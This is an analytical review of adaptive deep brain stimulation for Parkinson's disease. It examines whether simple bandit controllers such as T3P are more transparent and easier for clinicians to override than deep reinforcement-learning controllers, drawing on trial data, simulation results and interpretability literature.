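# Transparency of Reinforcement-Learning Brain-Stimulation Controllers: Can Clinicians Inspect and Override Simple Bandit Rules Where They Cannot Deep Networks?

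## Adaptive brain stimulation and the argument for simple controllers

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), an implanted device sends electrical pulses to a target deep in the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. A surgeon places a thin lead with several metal contacts in one of two small nuclei that help control movement, the subthalamic nucleus or the internal globus pallidus. A wire under the skin connects the lead to a battery-powered pulse generator near the collarbone. The treatment works well on average. HealthDay's *Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation Effective Long Term for Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports a study of 137 patients whose motor scores without medication were 51% better after one year and 36% better after five.

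Most of these devices deliver the same pulses all day. Some newer ones adjust themselves by a fixed rule, and regulators in Europe and the United States approved such a system for Parkinson's disease in 2025. Devices that learn from experience which settings suit their owner have hardly been used outside the laboratory. In *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026) propose that these devices learn by a very simple procedure called a multi-armed bandit. Their case rests partly on batteries and computing power, and partly on the claim that a neurologist could understand and correct a bandit, whereas a deep neural network would be opaque and hard to change.

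### What a clinician sets, and why fixed settings fall short

After surgery, a clinician programs the device by choosing which contact on the lead delivers the current, how strong the current is (amplitude), how many pulses the device sends per second (frequency) and how long each pulse lasts (pulse width). *Deep Brain Stimulation Programming 2.0* (Hell, Palleis and colleagues, 2019) describes this process as trial and error, with follow-up visits over months. The settings then stay fixed until someone changes them by hand.

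Parkinson's medication wears off between doses, so many patients move each day between "on" periods, when their symptoms are under control, and "off" periods, when stiffness and slowness return. A stimulation amplitude that suits an off period may be too strong at the peak of a dose, when the drug and current together can cause dyskinesia, a kind of involuntary movement. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) list slurred speech and a drained battery among the other drawbacks of constant stimulation. They also point out that exercise or a late dose can bias the tuning, because the clinician sees only the patient's condition that day.

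### Devices that follow a threshold

Adaptive DBS changes its settings automatically in response to a measured signal. The lead that delivers the pulses can also record the local field potential (LFP), the summed electrical activity of many neurons near an electrode. Engineers track the LFP's beta power, the strength of its oscillations at about 13 to 35 Hz. Beta power tends to be high when a patient is off and to fall when medication or stimulation takes effect, so it serves as a stand-in for symptoms. The controller is the software that selects which stimulation to deliver.

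The controller in the approved Medtronic system compares a brain signal with one or two thresholds. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes both versions as clinicians used them in ADAPT-PD, the system's main trial. With a single threshold, the current rises to an upper limit within 250 milliseconds once the signal has stayed above the threshold long enough, and drops to a lower limit just as fast when the signal falls below it. The dual-threshold version changes the current more slowly, raising it on a scale of 2.5 minutes when the signal is above the upper threshold, lowering it over 5 minutes when the signal is below the lower one, and keeping it constant in between.

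The clinician chooses all of these numbers for each patient. The upper limit is the strongest current that controls symptoms with minimal side effects when the patient is off medication, and the lower limit is the weakest current that still controls them when the patient is on it. To find the dual thresholds, the clinician holds the current at the lower limit for 30 seconds and takes the average signal as the upper threshold, then does the same at the upper limit to get the lower threshold. The lower current gives the upper threshold because beta rises as current falls. A period of adjustment follows, which could last two months in the trial. Patients could pause the adaptation at any time and return to their old continuous settings.

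This procedure involves no learning. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, note that a device that responds to feedback may or may not contain machine learning. Anyone who knows the thresholds, limits and ramp times can predict how the controller will respond to a given signal, and the current cannot leave the range the clinician allowed. Gupta and colleagues write that most adaptive approaches rely on deep networks. That may be true of the research literature on learned controllers, but it matters for the argument about bandits that the rule in Medtronic's approved device is already about as readable as a thermostat's.

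### Approvals and trial results

Medtronic (2025) announced European approval of its adaptive system on January 13, 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on February 24. Medtronic said the FDA based its decision on ADAPT-PD, according to Healio's *FDA approves first adaptive deep brain stimulation system for Parkinson’s disease* (2025). Newronika (2026), a Milan firm, announced European certification for the latest version of its own adaptive system in July 2026. Medtronic's European approval came eighteen months earlier, although G-MedTech's *Newronika Receives CE Mark for αDBS Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation System* describes Newronika's as the first of its kind.

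ADAPT-PD enrolled 68 people who were already stable on continuous DBS. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports on 40 who used the dual-threshold mode and 35 who used the single-threshold mode at home. Participants kept diaries of their "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia. The goal was for a participant to lose less than two hours of that time per day compared with continuous stimulation, and 91% met it with two thresholds and 79% with one. The single-threshold mode used about 15% less electrical energy.

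This is decent evidence that adaptive DBS is tolerable and roughly as good as the patients' previous treatment, but weaker evidence that it is better. The investigators chose the two-hour cut-off after the fact, and the comparison with continuous stimulation was open-label, so patients' expectations could have biased their diaries. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, make both criticisms and add that the trial excluded people who could not tolerate the adaptive modes during set-up. They count 22 patients who did better with dual thresholds and 13 who did worse; with a single threshold, 13 did better and 16 did worse. They also observe that patients chose a mode that had given them fewer good hours almost as often as one that had given them more. It is therefore not obvious what the score should measure if a device is to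 learn from one.

In a smaller study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, eight patients tried the commercial dual-threshold mode for two weeks, knowing which mode they had. Overall well-being improved across the group, and six of the eight stayed on that mode. However, the clinicians had trouble choosing the signal and setting the thresholds, and the device sometimes adapted to electrical artefacts instead of to the disease. Koeglsperger and colleagues advise reviewing the thresholds periodically because beta power shifts with medication, disease progression and stimulation itself. A learning controller is appealing largely because it might retune the thresholds on its own.

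### Controllers that learn

A policy is the rule a controller uses to choose a stimulation setting based on what it has measured or learned. "If beta power is above the upper threshold, raise the current" is part of a hand-written policy. In reinforcement learning, the controller learns its policy by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. In the controller that Gupta and colleagues propose, the reward falls when beta power rises and when the device uses more current.

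A device that learns by trial has to explore, which means sometimes trying an option to learn about it even though another currently looks better. For example, if 155 Hz has earned the best rewards so far, the device might still stimulate at 105 Hz for a second to see what happens, and the patient experiences any effects of that test.

A multi-armed bandit is a learning rule that tries options from a fixed list and favours those with the best observed reward, without modelling how one choice changes the next situation. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, so each option is called an "arm". Here an arm is one pair of stimulation frequency and amplitude. The bandit stores an estimated reward for each arm in a value table. The estimate can be a simple running average. If 130 Hz at 2 milliamps has averaged a reward of 0.60 over four trials and a fifth trial yields 0.50,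 the new entry is 0.60 + (0.50 − 0.60)/5, or 0.58.

A contextual bandit also uses measurements taken before each decision. The one in *ε-Neural Thompson Sampling of Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (2024) uses the recent course of beta power to choose a stimulation frequency, so its choice may change with the patient's condition. It chooses every two seconds, on the assumption that the effect of each choice lasts no longer than that. It is a neural bandit, meaning that it estimates rewards with a neural network rather than a table or a short formula.

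Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) is learning by trial and reward in which a neural network represents the policy or the estimated values. It usually looks further ahead than a bandit. Where a bandit asks which arm pays best now, deep RL tries to maximise a sum over future rewards,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A controller of this sort could in principle accept a slightly worse second now for a better minute later. The example that Gupta and colleagues use as their main rival comes from *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025). Every tenth of a second its network takes in six features of the neural signals and puts out a frequency and an amplitude. There is no list of arms to look up, only a large set of numerical weights that turn one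 group of numbers into another.

### Where learned controllers stand in late 2026

Most of this work has used computer models of the brain. Gupta and colleagues ran their bandit on real microcontrollers but tested it on a simulation of the basal ganglia and thalamus, and they state that reinforcement learning has not yet reached commercial stimulators. Despite its title, *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* also used a model, a brain-on-chip version of the same regions. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson’s Disease*, Ravivarapu, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) identify the obstacles as the amount of data these methods need, unstable exploration and the limits of implantable hardware.

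Newer results are similar. *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (2026) describes a controller built from a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in brief pulses as neurons do. It cut the unhealthy oscillations in a simulated brain by 45% on average over ten training runs. But the simulated brain was always ill, so the best-rewarded policy was to stimulate as hard as possible. A good score on such a test doesn't show that a controller would adapt sensibly to a person whose condition changes by the hour.

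A few studies have tested deep RL controllers on people. Gao and colleagues tried one on four people with Parkinson's disease during clinic visits, and found that it controlled symptoms about as well as continuous DBS while using less energy. In *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS*, Humaidan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a deep RL algorithm to time magnetic pulses to the brains of 25 healthy volunteers, without an implant.

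Zahran and colleagues distinguish technical proof of concept from independent validation, prospective clinical testing, regulated use and demonstrated benefit to patients. They hold that proof of concept supports only a claim of technical feasibility. The bandit controller is still at that stage, while the deep network, supposedly the less trustworthy design, has some data from patients.

### The argument for a controller that clinicians can read

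Gupta and colleagues describe their bandit as "transparent and easier for the neurologist to understand and modify". They say that neural networks make the decision process opaque, and that this reduces trust in the clinic. There is an audience for the claim: Koeglsperger and colleagues, who are mostly clinicians, call transparent and interpretable algorithms essential as these devices develop. Nobody seems to have set the reasoning out in full, however. Reconstructed from what its proponents write, it has five premises:

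1. A clinician can read a bandit's rule and its learned values.
2. A clinician cannot read a deep network's.
3. Reading the rule tells the clinician what the treatment will do.
4. A clinician can override a bad choice in a bandit, but not easily in a network.
5. Clinicians who have such a controller will judge it and correct it well.

The conclusion is that a stimulator that learns should learn by a bandit.

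Gupta and colleagues argue openly that the bandit is readable, that the deep network is opaque, and that the bandit can change course more easily. They support the last claim with a simulation in which a user reports discomfort with the bandit's chosen setting, and the algorithm removes that setting and moves to the next best. A network that turns each state directly into an action, they say, has no obvious second choice. Another premise, that the bandit's estimated rewards reflect how the patient is doing, stays mostly implicit. Reading the table can help a clinician plan treatment only if this premise is true, but the table shows how the controller ranks the settings, which is different from how they affect a patient's tremor or speech.

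The premises also support different parts of the argument. If networks turned out to be easier to inspect than proponents think, the bandit would be just as readable but would lose its advantage. If reading the rule did not reveal what the treatment will do, the bandit might keep its advantage, but that advantage might be worth little. Premise 1 also requires a short table or formula, which not every bandit has. A neural bandit, for example, computes its estimates with a network, so the categories "bandit" and "deep network" overlap.

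Gao and colleagues also expect clinicians to want some justification before a new controller is used in a patient, but they would provide it with a forecast of the controller's performance. They calculate the forecast from records of earlier sessions, so nobody has to read the network. A defender of bandits can reply that a forecast covers the average session, while a clinician has to treat the individual patient. That seems right, but it makes the argument depend even more on premise 3.

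In tests by Gupta and colleagues, the bandit needed no prior training and settled on a setting in under two minutes on small chips, while the deep RL controller could not be trained on the same chips. These engineering advantages may be reason enough to prefer the bandit even if the argument from transparency fails.

Proponents mostly take premise 5 for granted. The intervention in their demonstration was a scripted event in a simulation, and no neurologist in the experiments looked at a value table, decided that an entry was wrong and changed it.

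## How a bandit controller chooses a setting, and what it shows

Working through the controller is a way to check the first premise, that a clinician can read a bandit's rule and values. Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026) first posted the algorithm, T3P (Time and Threshold-Triggered Pruned), in January 2026 in *Resource-Conscious RL Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, which they later revised and renamed *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*. T3P is a textbook bandit that also drops its worst settings early and starts learning again when a timer runs out or beta power shifts.

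### From 31 settings to one

T3P chooses among 31 arms. Thirty of them combine one of six frequencies (55, 80, 105, 130, 155 or 180 Hz) with one of five amplitudes (1,000 to 5,000 microamps per square centimetre, in steps of 1,000), and the last is no stimulation. The amplitudes are current densities because the simulated neurons take their input in that form. Clinicians program real devices in milliamps, so a table for the clinic would have to use those units instead. The bandit does not choose the contact on the lead or the pulse width, so someone still has to set those by hand.

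Learning proceeds in rounds of one second. In each round the device stimulates with one arm, records the LFP, calculates beta power and works out the reward. The full procedure is short:

1. The device tries every arm once and stores the reward as that arm's first value.
2. It sorts the arms by value, keeps the best 25 and drops the other six.
3. In each later round it plays the arm with the highest value, except that with a small probability ε it plays one of the 25 at random.
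4. The probability ε starts at 0.2 and falls by 0.025 a round until it reaches zero. From then on the device always plays the arm with the highest value.

The usual name for step 3 is epsilon-greedy choice. After every trial the device updates the running average Q of the arm a that it has just played:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + [r − Q(a)] / n(a)

Here r is the new reward and n(a) is the number of times the device has played that arm, counting the latest trial. In round t after the first pass through the arms, the probability of a random choice is

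ε(t) = max(0, 0.2 − 0.025 × (t − 1))

which gives 20% in the first of these rounds, 17.5% in the second and 2.5% in the eighth. Gupta and colleagues chose the starting value of 0.2 and the number 25 by trying many combinations on their simulated brain, ten runs each, and taking the pair that collected the most reward.

### A small value table

In this invented example, the controller keeps four of five arms. The values are negative because the weights in the actual reward formula limit rewards to between −0.9 and 0.1.

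| Arm | First trial | Later trials | Final value | Seconds of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 Hz, 1,000 | −0.22 | −0.20, −0.24 | −0.22 | 3 |
| 130 Hz, 2,000 | −0.20 | −0.28 | −0.24 | 2 |
| 155 Hz, 2,000 | −0.26 | none | −0.26 | 1 |
| 180 Hz, 3,000 | −0.35 | −0.37 | −0.36 | 2 |
| Off | −0.60 | dropped | −0.60 | 1 |

After the first pass, 130 Hz at 2,000 leads with −0.20, and the controller drops the "off" setting. In the next round it tries the leader again and gets −0.28. The leader's average falls to −0.20 + (−0.28 + 0.20)/2, or −0.24, so 155 Hz at 1,000 takes the lead with −0.22. The controller tries that setting and gets −0.20, which raises its average to −0.21. Then the controller randomly picks 180 Hz at 3,000, which does badly a second time. In the fourth round it returns to 155 Hz at 1,000 and gets −0.24, which brings that setting's average back to −0.22.

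The example also shows that this kind of rule corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. If an arm has a lucky first second, it rises to the top of the list, the controller plays it again, and its average comes down. An arm with an unlucky first second sinks, and the controller returns to it only through a random draw. Values near the top therefore get some checking, while those further down mostly stay as the first trial left them.

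### What a clinician could read from the list

A clinician with no training in machine learning could tell from such a table, within a few seconds, what the device will do next. It will keep delivering 155 Hz at 1,000. If that setting causes trouble, the next candidate is 130 Hz at 2,000, and "off" is ruled out because its one trial went badly. Apart from the restart, the table and the four steps above are the whole controller. So the first premise holds up well for T3P, in the narrow sense that a clinician can predict the device's next action.

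It's harder to say how much the bandit's list would add to what clinicians already have. *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming*, a 2025 review, describes how clinicians using Medtronic's Percept stimulator can watch the beta peak live as they turn up the current, looking for the level at which it drops. The stimulator can then log beta activity for up to 60 days between visits. The bandit's list would cover combinations of frequency and amplitude that nobody has time to test in a visit, and the device could redo it at home. But a clinician at the programming session can also see that a hand has loosened or that speech has started to slur, information the bandit's sweep doesn't have.

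The table also omits the patient's condition during the trials and how uncertain each value is, both of which a clinician would probably want to know. T3P is not a contextual bandit, so it stores one value per arm whether the patient was at the peak of a dose or three hours past it. In the example, the top two arms differ by 0.02, but two trials of the same arm differed by 0.08, so the order of the top two is close to a guess. T3P stores the number of trials, which a display could show, but not how much the rewards varied.

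Other simple bandits do better here. *ε-Neural Thompson Sampling of Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson Disease Treatment* sets out a standard alternative, the upper confidence bound rule, before going on to its own method. That rule adds a margin to each arm's average and plays the arm with the highest total. In its basic form the margin is

√(2 log(1/δ) / n(a))

where δ is the accepted chance of error. An arm with one trial has a margin twice as wide as an arm with four, and a clinician could read the margin off the same table as the value. Gupta and colleagues tested a rule of this type on their simulated brain. It found the same best setting as T3P, only more slowly.

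Nobody has yet tested whether clinicians would read these tables correctly.

### Why every run takes 39 rounds

Gupta and colleagues measured how long T3P takes to "converge" on two small microcontrollers, each at four clock speeds. The times range from 42.9 to 93.6 seconds, and the paper calls anything under two minutes clinically acceptable. A round takes longer on a slower chip, because the chip needs more time to calculate beta power after the one-second recording. These are three of the eight results:

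| Chip and clock speed | Length of a round | Time to converge | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESP32-P4, 360 MHz | 1.1 s | 42.9 s | 39 |
| ESP32-S3, 80 MHz | 1.7 s | 66.3 s | 39 |
| ESP32-S3, 40 MHz | 2.4 s | 93.6 s | 39 |

The other five also come to exactly 39 rounds, which is the 31 trials of the first pass plus the eight rounds ε takes to fall from 0.2 to zero. "Time to converge" here is therefore the time until the schedule runs out. If random noise replaced the brain signal, the controller would still converge after 39 rounds, to whichever arm happened to score highest. The figure is useful for judging how long a patient would have to sit through the search, but it doesn't show whether the values have settled.

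The eight later rounds add very little evidence. The expected number of random choices is the sum of the eight probabilities:

0.2 + 0.175 + 0.15 + 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.075 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.9

So an average run contains about one random choice after the first pass, and about 38% of runs contain none. The remaining rounds go to whichever arm is in the lead. Even if each of the eight rounds went to a different arm, 23 of the 31 values, including all six dropped ones, would still each be based on a single second of data.

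By this arithmetic, pruning also looks less important than the name T3P suggests. With 0.9 random choices per run spread evenly over 31 arms, the six worst arms would come up about 0.17 times per run if the controller kept them. Pruning therefore spares the patient roughly one second at a bad setting in every six runs. The paper's tuning results are consistent with this, since the number of arms kept made less difference when ε was below 0.4. Most of T3P's lead over the ordinary epsilon-greedy bandit, which had an exploration rate of 0.4 in the comparison, probably comes from trying every arm once and then exploring very little.

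Gupta and colleagues observed that one trial per arm was enough to estimate its average reward, and that arms with below-average rewards in the first pass never turned out to be the best. They chose one-second recordings because those shorter than half a second were too unreliable to tell good arms from bad ones. In almost every run, T3P settled on 155 Hz at 1,000, which also had the highest average reward over all their experiments. This is good evidence that a single second is enough in this simulator. They describe these observations as domain knowledge, but all of them come from one computer model, whose signals are presumably steadier than those of a person who walks, talks, sleeps and takes medication.

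### One second of data in a patient

Recordings from patients suggest that one second would be too short. In *Toward therapeutic electrophysiology* (2022), Feldmann, Lofredi and colleagues raised the stimulation current step by step in ten people with Parkinson's disease who were off their medication, stopping when side effects appeared. They averaged beta power over 30 seconds at each step. Beta power fell as the current rose, which is encouraging for controllers that rely on it. Beta power took time to recover after stimulation stopped, and was back at its starting level after 13 seconds in 60% of the patients.

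A sweep with one-second trials would go through a dozen other settings in that time, so each trial would measure the combined effects of the current arm and the ones before it. The published procedure goes through the arms in numerical order, so the error would not average out over repeated sweeps. If the list runs through all the amplitudes at one frequency before moving to the next, the weakest setting at 80 Hz always comes right after the strongest at 55 Hz, and its measurement includes some of the stronger setting's effect. A random order or a pause between trials would help, but a 13-second pause would lengthen the first pass from 31 seconds to more than seven minutes.

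Symptoms can take much longer to change than beta power. Cooper, Driesslein and colleagues analysed 14 patients in *Anatomical Targets Associated with Abrupt versus Gradual Washout* (2014). The patients tapped finger and thumb together for 20 seconds every two minutes, before and after an experimenter turned off their stimulator. Part of the benefit usually vanished abruptly and the rest faded over the following minutes. The abrupt part made up as much as 85% of the benefit in some patients and none in others, depending on where the lead was. For a patient whose benefit only faded gradually, even a perfect measurement of movement during a one-second trial would have shown almost nothing about the setting.

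Neither study tested a bandit, so the size of the problem in practice can only be inferred. If one setting is clearly better than the others, some blurring might do no harm. But the bandit relies on an assumption that its table does not show, which is that the brain responds to each setting within a second and that the effect of the previous setting fades just as fast. Otherwise, the reward in each row does not belong only to the setting in that row. *ε-Neural Thompson Sampling of Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson Disease Treatment* tests rewards that reach the controller five or ten rounds late, but that is a different problem, because each late reward still belongs to a single arm.

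Gupta and colleagues write that other work has found their range of frequencies and amplitudes safe *in vivo* (in a living body), but the two papers they cite for this both used computer models. One is *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation*, which describes the other as a simulation study. Before the first sweep, a clinician would have to remove any arms that the particular patient can't tolerate, and the list format makes that easy.

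### What the printed rule leaves out

A clinician, engineer or regulator who wants to read the rule will presumably start with the pseudocode (a structured outline of the program) that Gupta and colleagues print. It matches their prose description of the first pass, the pruning and the epsilon-greedy choice, but not of the restart, which gives the algorithm half of its name.

According to the prose, learning restarts when a countdown timer elapses, or when beta power deviates from its reading by more than a threshold. The pseudocode lists beta power and a "deviation threshold δ" among its inputs but never compares them, and it has no timer. After the pruning, the program enters an infinite loop, so it can't reach the last line, which returns the best arm. It also never uses its input for the number of decay steps.

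The symbol δ does turn up again, in the line that lowers ε:

ε ← max(ε_min, ε_start − δ · t)

In this line, δ is the amount by which ε falls each round, given in the text as 0.025. δ therefore stands for both a shift in brain activity and the speed at which the controller stops exploring. Suppose an engineer follows the pseudocode literally, and a clinician later raises δ to 0.1 so that the device will restart less often. Restarts would not change, because the program contains no test for them. But ε would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 to zero, and exploration would end after two rounds instead of eight.

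This is most likely a slip in the write-up, not in the software that ran the experiments, and a few lines could correct it. But it affects the part of the controller that matters most for daily life with the device. The description of the algorithm omits the length of the timer, the size of the shift in beta power, and whether a restart clears the value table. If a restart kept the old counts, the controller would barely respond to a change in the brain. After an hour on one setting, n(a) for that arm would be about 3,600, so a new trial would move the average by only 1/3,600 of the difference between its result and the current average. If a restart cleared the counts, the patient would have to go through all 31 settings again, which would happen 24 times a day with an hourly timer.

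The bandit is still readable despite these gaps. A careful reader can find them because the rule is only about twenty lines long, and a comparable error would be much harder to find in a neural network's weights. But the reader can inspect only the rule as written, and in this case would have to guess at part of what the device does.

### Results in the simulated brain

Gupta and colleagues compared T3P with fixed stimulation and with the deep RL controller from *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation*. That controller uses TD3, in which one network picks the setting and two others estimate the future reward it will bring. The simulated brain has ten neurons in each region.

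| Condition | Beta power | "Power use" |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy model | 348,000 | – |
| Parkinson's model, no stimulation | 896,000 | – |
| Fixed DBS | 361,000 | 492 |
| TD3 deep RL controller | 336,000 | 341 |
| T3P bandit | 189,951 | 216 |

On these numbers, the bandit does much better than TD3, with 43% lower beta power and 37% lower power use. The rows for fixed DBS, TD3 and the two unstimulated model brains come from the earlier paper, which shares several authors with this one. The earlier paper lists 494 for fixed DBS, while the new one lists 492.

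The last column is not a measurement of the brain or of a battery. It is the root mean square of the stimulation current, and for pulses of constant width it follows directly from the setting:

amplitude × √(frequency × pulse width)

For T3P's chosen arm this is 1,000 × √(155 × 0.0003), or about 216. For fixed DBS at 130 Hz and 2,500 it is 494, so the earlier figure looks like the correct one. Energy delivered to a fixed resistance rises with the square of this quantity, so the bandit's saving in delivered energy would be larger than it appears in the table, about 60% against TD3. Battery drain may not fall by the same percentage, because a stimulator also loses energy in its own circuits.

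T3P's result also comes from a constant setting. Once the bandit has converged, it delivers 155 Hz at 1,000 until the next restart. The comparison with fixed DBS is therefore between two fixed settings, one that a search picked for this model and one that Gupta and colleagues took as typical for patients. It shows that the search works, though trying the same 31 settings by hand on the same model would have found the same one. The figures don't show how well T3P adjusts to changes in a patient over a day.

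The comparison with TD3 has a different weakness, because the two controllers had different rewards. T3P's reward depended mainly on beta power, the quantity in the table. TD3's reward depended on slower activity, at 1 to 20 Hz, in a signal related to the synapses of the globus pallidus, and its lower beta power was a by-product. Its designers also put 85% of the energy penalty on frequency and 15% on amplitude, because high frequencies can cause a weak voice, trouble with eye movements and nausea. TD3 used a lower average frequency than the bandit (135 Hz against 155) and a higher amplitude (1,690 against 1,000), which is roughly consistent with its reward. To find out whether a table beats a network, someone would have to give both the same reward, and as far as the paper shows, nobody has done that.

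Gupta and colleagues suggest other reasons for TD3's weaker performance. It reads brain activity for only a tenth of a second at a time, which they consider too short for a reliable estimate, and some of its six input features may be mostly noise. Both explanations are plausible, but these are faults of this particular controller, and a designer could fix them and keep the network.

In the table, TD3 brought beta power to within 4% of the healthy model's level, while T3P pushed it 45% below that level. Gupta and colleagues take the low value as a sign that the symptoms are under control. They might be right, but a model without a body has no symptoms to check, and it is not obvious that beta power so far below the healthy level is an improvement on it. The beta values in the table are also averages across individual neurons, calculated that way to match the earlier paper. DBS leads don't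 normally record single neurons, and T3P itself learns from a more realistic signal that pools all ten.

Finally, the table favours the bandit by leaving out the learning phase of both controllers. TD3 learns in advance on a computer, while T3P learns on the patient, and does so again after each restart. By the formula above, the current averages about 535 during a full sweep of the 31 arms, which is more than twice the level after convergence and more than fixed DBS. It peaks at about 1,160, for 180 Hz at 5,000. If restarts are rare, the sweep hardly affects the battery, but the patient may notice it more than anything else the device does.

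### What it costs to run

The bandit's main engineering advantage is that it can learn on a chip small enough to implant, while TD3 cannot, although Gupta and colleagues leave the full closed loop in hardware for future work. Part of the difference is the amount of data. TD3 learned from up to 5,000 steps of 0.1 seconds each, or about eight minutes of simulated brain activity, while T3P learned from 39 seconds. The larger obstacle for TD3 is computing time, because deep RL can take hours to train even on graphics processors.

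The energy figures are less favourable. The chip drew at least 91.9 milliwatts while T3P was learning and 82.2 after it had converged. Gupta and colleagues compare the lower figure with six existing research and commercial devices. T3P uses less power than three of them, but Medtronic's Summit RC+S draws 2.5 milliwatts and its older Activa PC+S about 0.5, both with simpler policies. *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* puts the power needed for the stimulation pulses themselves at between a few hundred microwatts and a milliwatt. On the chip that Gupta and colleagues used, the controller would consume roughly a hundred times as much power as the stimulation whose energy use it is meant to reduce.

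Most of the 82.2-milliwatt power draw is probably avoidable. The chips were general-purpose, and the heaviest computation was calculating beta power from 100,000 samples per round, whereas the Summit RC+S takes 1,000 samples a second. Choosing an arm from a table uses almost no power. Because that choice accounts for so little of the total, the measurement isn't evidence that bandits use less power than networks.

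The spiking network in *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* ran on a specialised chip at 0.52 milliwatts. A 5 watt-hour battery would power it for about 9,600 hours, or more than a year, but would power T3P's chip for only about 61 hours. The comparison favours the network because it had finished learning before it was put on the chip, it worked with a model of a rat's brain, and it received the firing of 80 individual neurons as input, so it didn't have to calculate beta power. The result still shows that a deep network can run within an implant's power budget once it has been trained elsewhere. The bandit's remaining engineering advantage is that it can learn inside the patient, which also makes its table change over time.

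## What it means for a learning controller to be transparent

A clinician who has T3P's value table can predict what the device will do in the next second. The clinician might also want to know why one setting ranks above another, or how the ranking will have changed by next week. A controller can be transparent in one of these respects but not the others. Gupta and colleagues call their bandit transparent without distinguishing these meanings, which makes the first premise hard to test.

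### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, drew the distinctions that many later writers start from. He was examining the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not, and he found that people who made it rarely defined the word. He separated three properties:

- A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction".
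- It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the learning procedure, for example well enough to prove that training will settle on a single solution.

T3P is simulatable, since choosing a setting means finding the largest of 25 numbers, and decomposable, since each number is the average reward of a named setting. Its algorithmic transparency is more mixed. Anyone can work out that it stops exploring after 39 rounds, but it isn't guaranteed to stop on the best setting, and Gupta and colleagues found that with too little exploration it sometimes stopped on a worse one. The upper confidence bound rule is more transparent in this respect, because each trial of a poor setting narrows that setting's margin until the rule chooses another.

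Later authors have changed the meaning of algorithmic transparency. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term to mean that people can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses it in much the same way while citing Lipton. The change hardly matters for a model that has finished learning, but for a bandit, the newer definition leaves out the running averages, random trials and restarts, the parts that will later change the patient's treatment.

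Researchers can test whether people understand a model in these ways. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and about how it behaves when one variable moves through a range. Clinicians could answer similar questions about a value table, such as which setting the device would choose if the leading setting's average fell by 0.05.

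### Explanations from outside the controller

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output produced by a separate method. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes the usual kind as a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the first one does. Because the second model may not reproduce everything, an explanation might correctly link a stimulator's increases in current to high beta power in general and still be wrong about a particular increase.

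The longer 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a reinforcement-learning system in which one model chose actions and a second learned to describe the strategy in words by imitating human players' explanations. Such descriptions can sound plausible without matching what drives the choices. A value table doesn't have this problem, because the controller uses the same table to choose. This is probably the greatest advantage of bandits for clinicians, and any controller simple enough to read directly shares it.

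In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained deep networks to play video games, then fitted decision trees and linear models to copy the networks' choices. If a device runs the network and a clinician reads such a tree, the tree is a post-hoc explanation. If the device runs the tree, the tree is the controller, and a clinician can understand what the device does without knowing where the tree differs from the network.

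Their trees also show that a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. For the games played from screen images, the trees' inputs were 16 numbers that a neural network computed from the picture. A person could follow the branches ("if feature 7 is below 0.3, go left") without knowing what feature 7 stands for. Such a tree seems to be a counterexample to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey that treats every simulatable model as decomposable.

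### Four things a clinician might inspect

Lipton limited his analysis to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and left reinforcement learning for later work. The models he discussed mostly stay the same once training ends, but a controller that learns inside a patient keeps changing. A clinician who inspects it therefore has to choose whether to examine its present setting, its decision rule, its learned values or the process that will change those values.

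The table applies this to the approved dual-threshold device, to T3P, and to ε-NeuralTS, the neural bandit from *ε-Neural Thompson Sampling of Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson Disease Treatment*.

| | Dual-threshold device | T3P | ε-NeuralTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present setting | A current between two limits | One of 31 settings | One of 13 frequencies |
| Decision rule | Compare the signal with two thresholds | Play the highest value, with a few random trials early on | Estimate a reward for each frequency, usually add noise, play the highest |
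| Learned values | None | An average and a trial count for each setting | Thousands of network weights |
| Process of change | A clinician reprograms it | Running averages, pruning, restarts | Retraining on past choices and rewards |

Any of these devices could display its current setting, and so could one that runs a deep network. The decision rules are all short. ε-NeuralTS is harder to read because of its learned values and the way it revises them.

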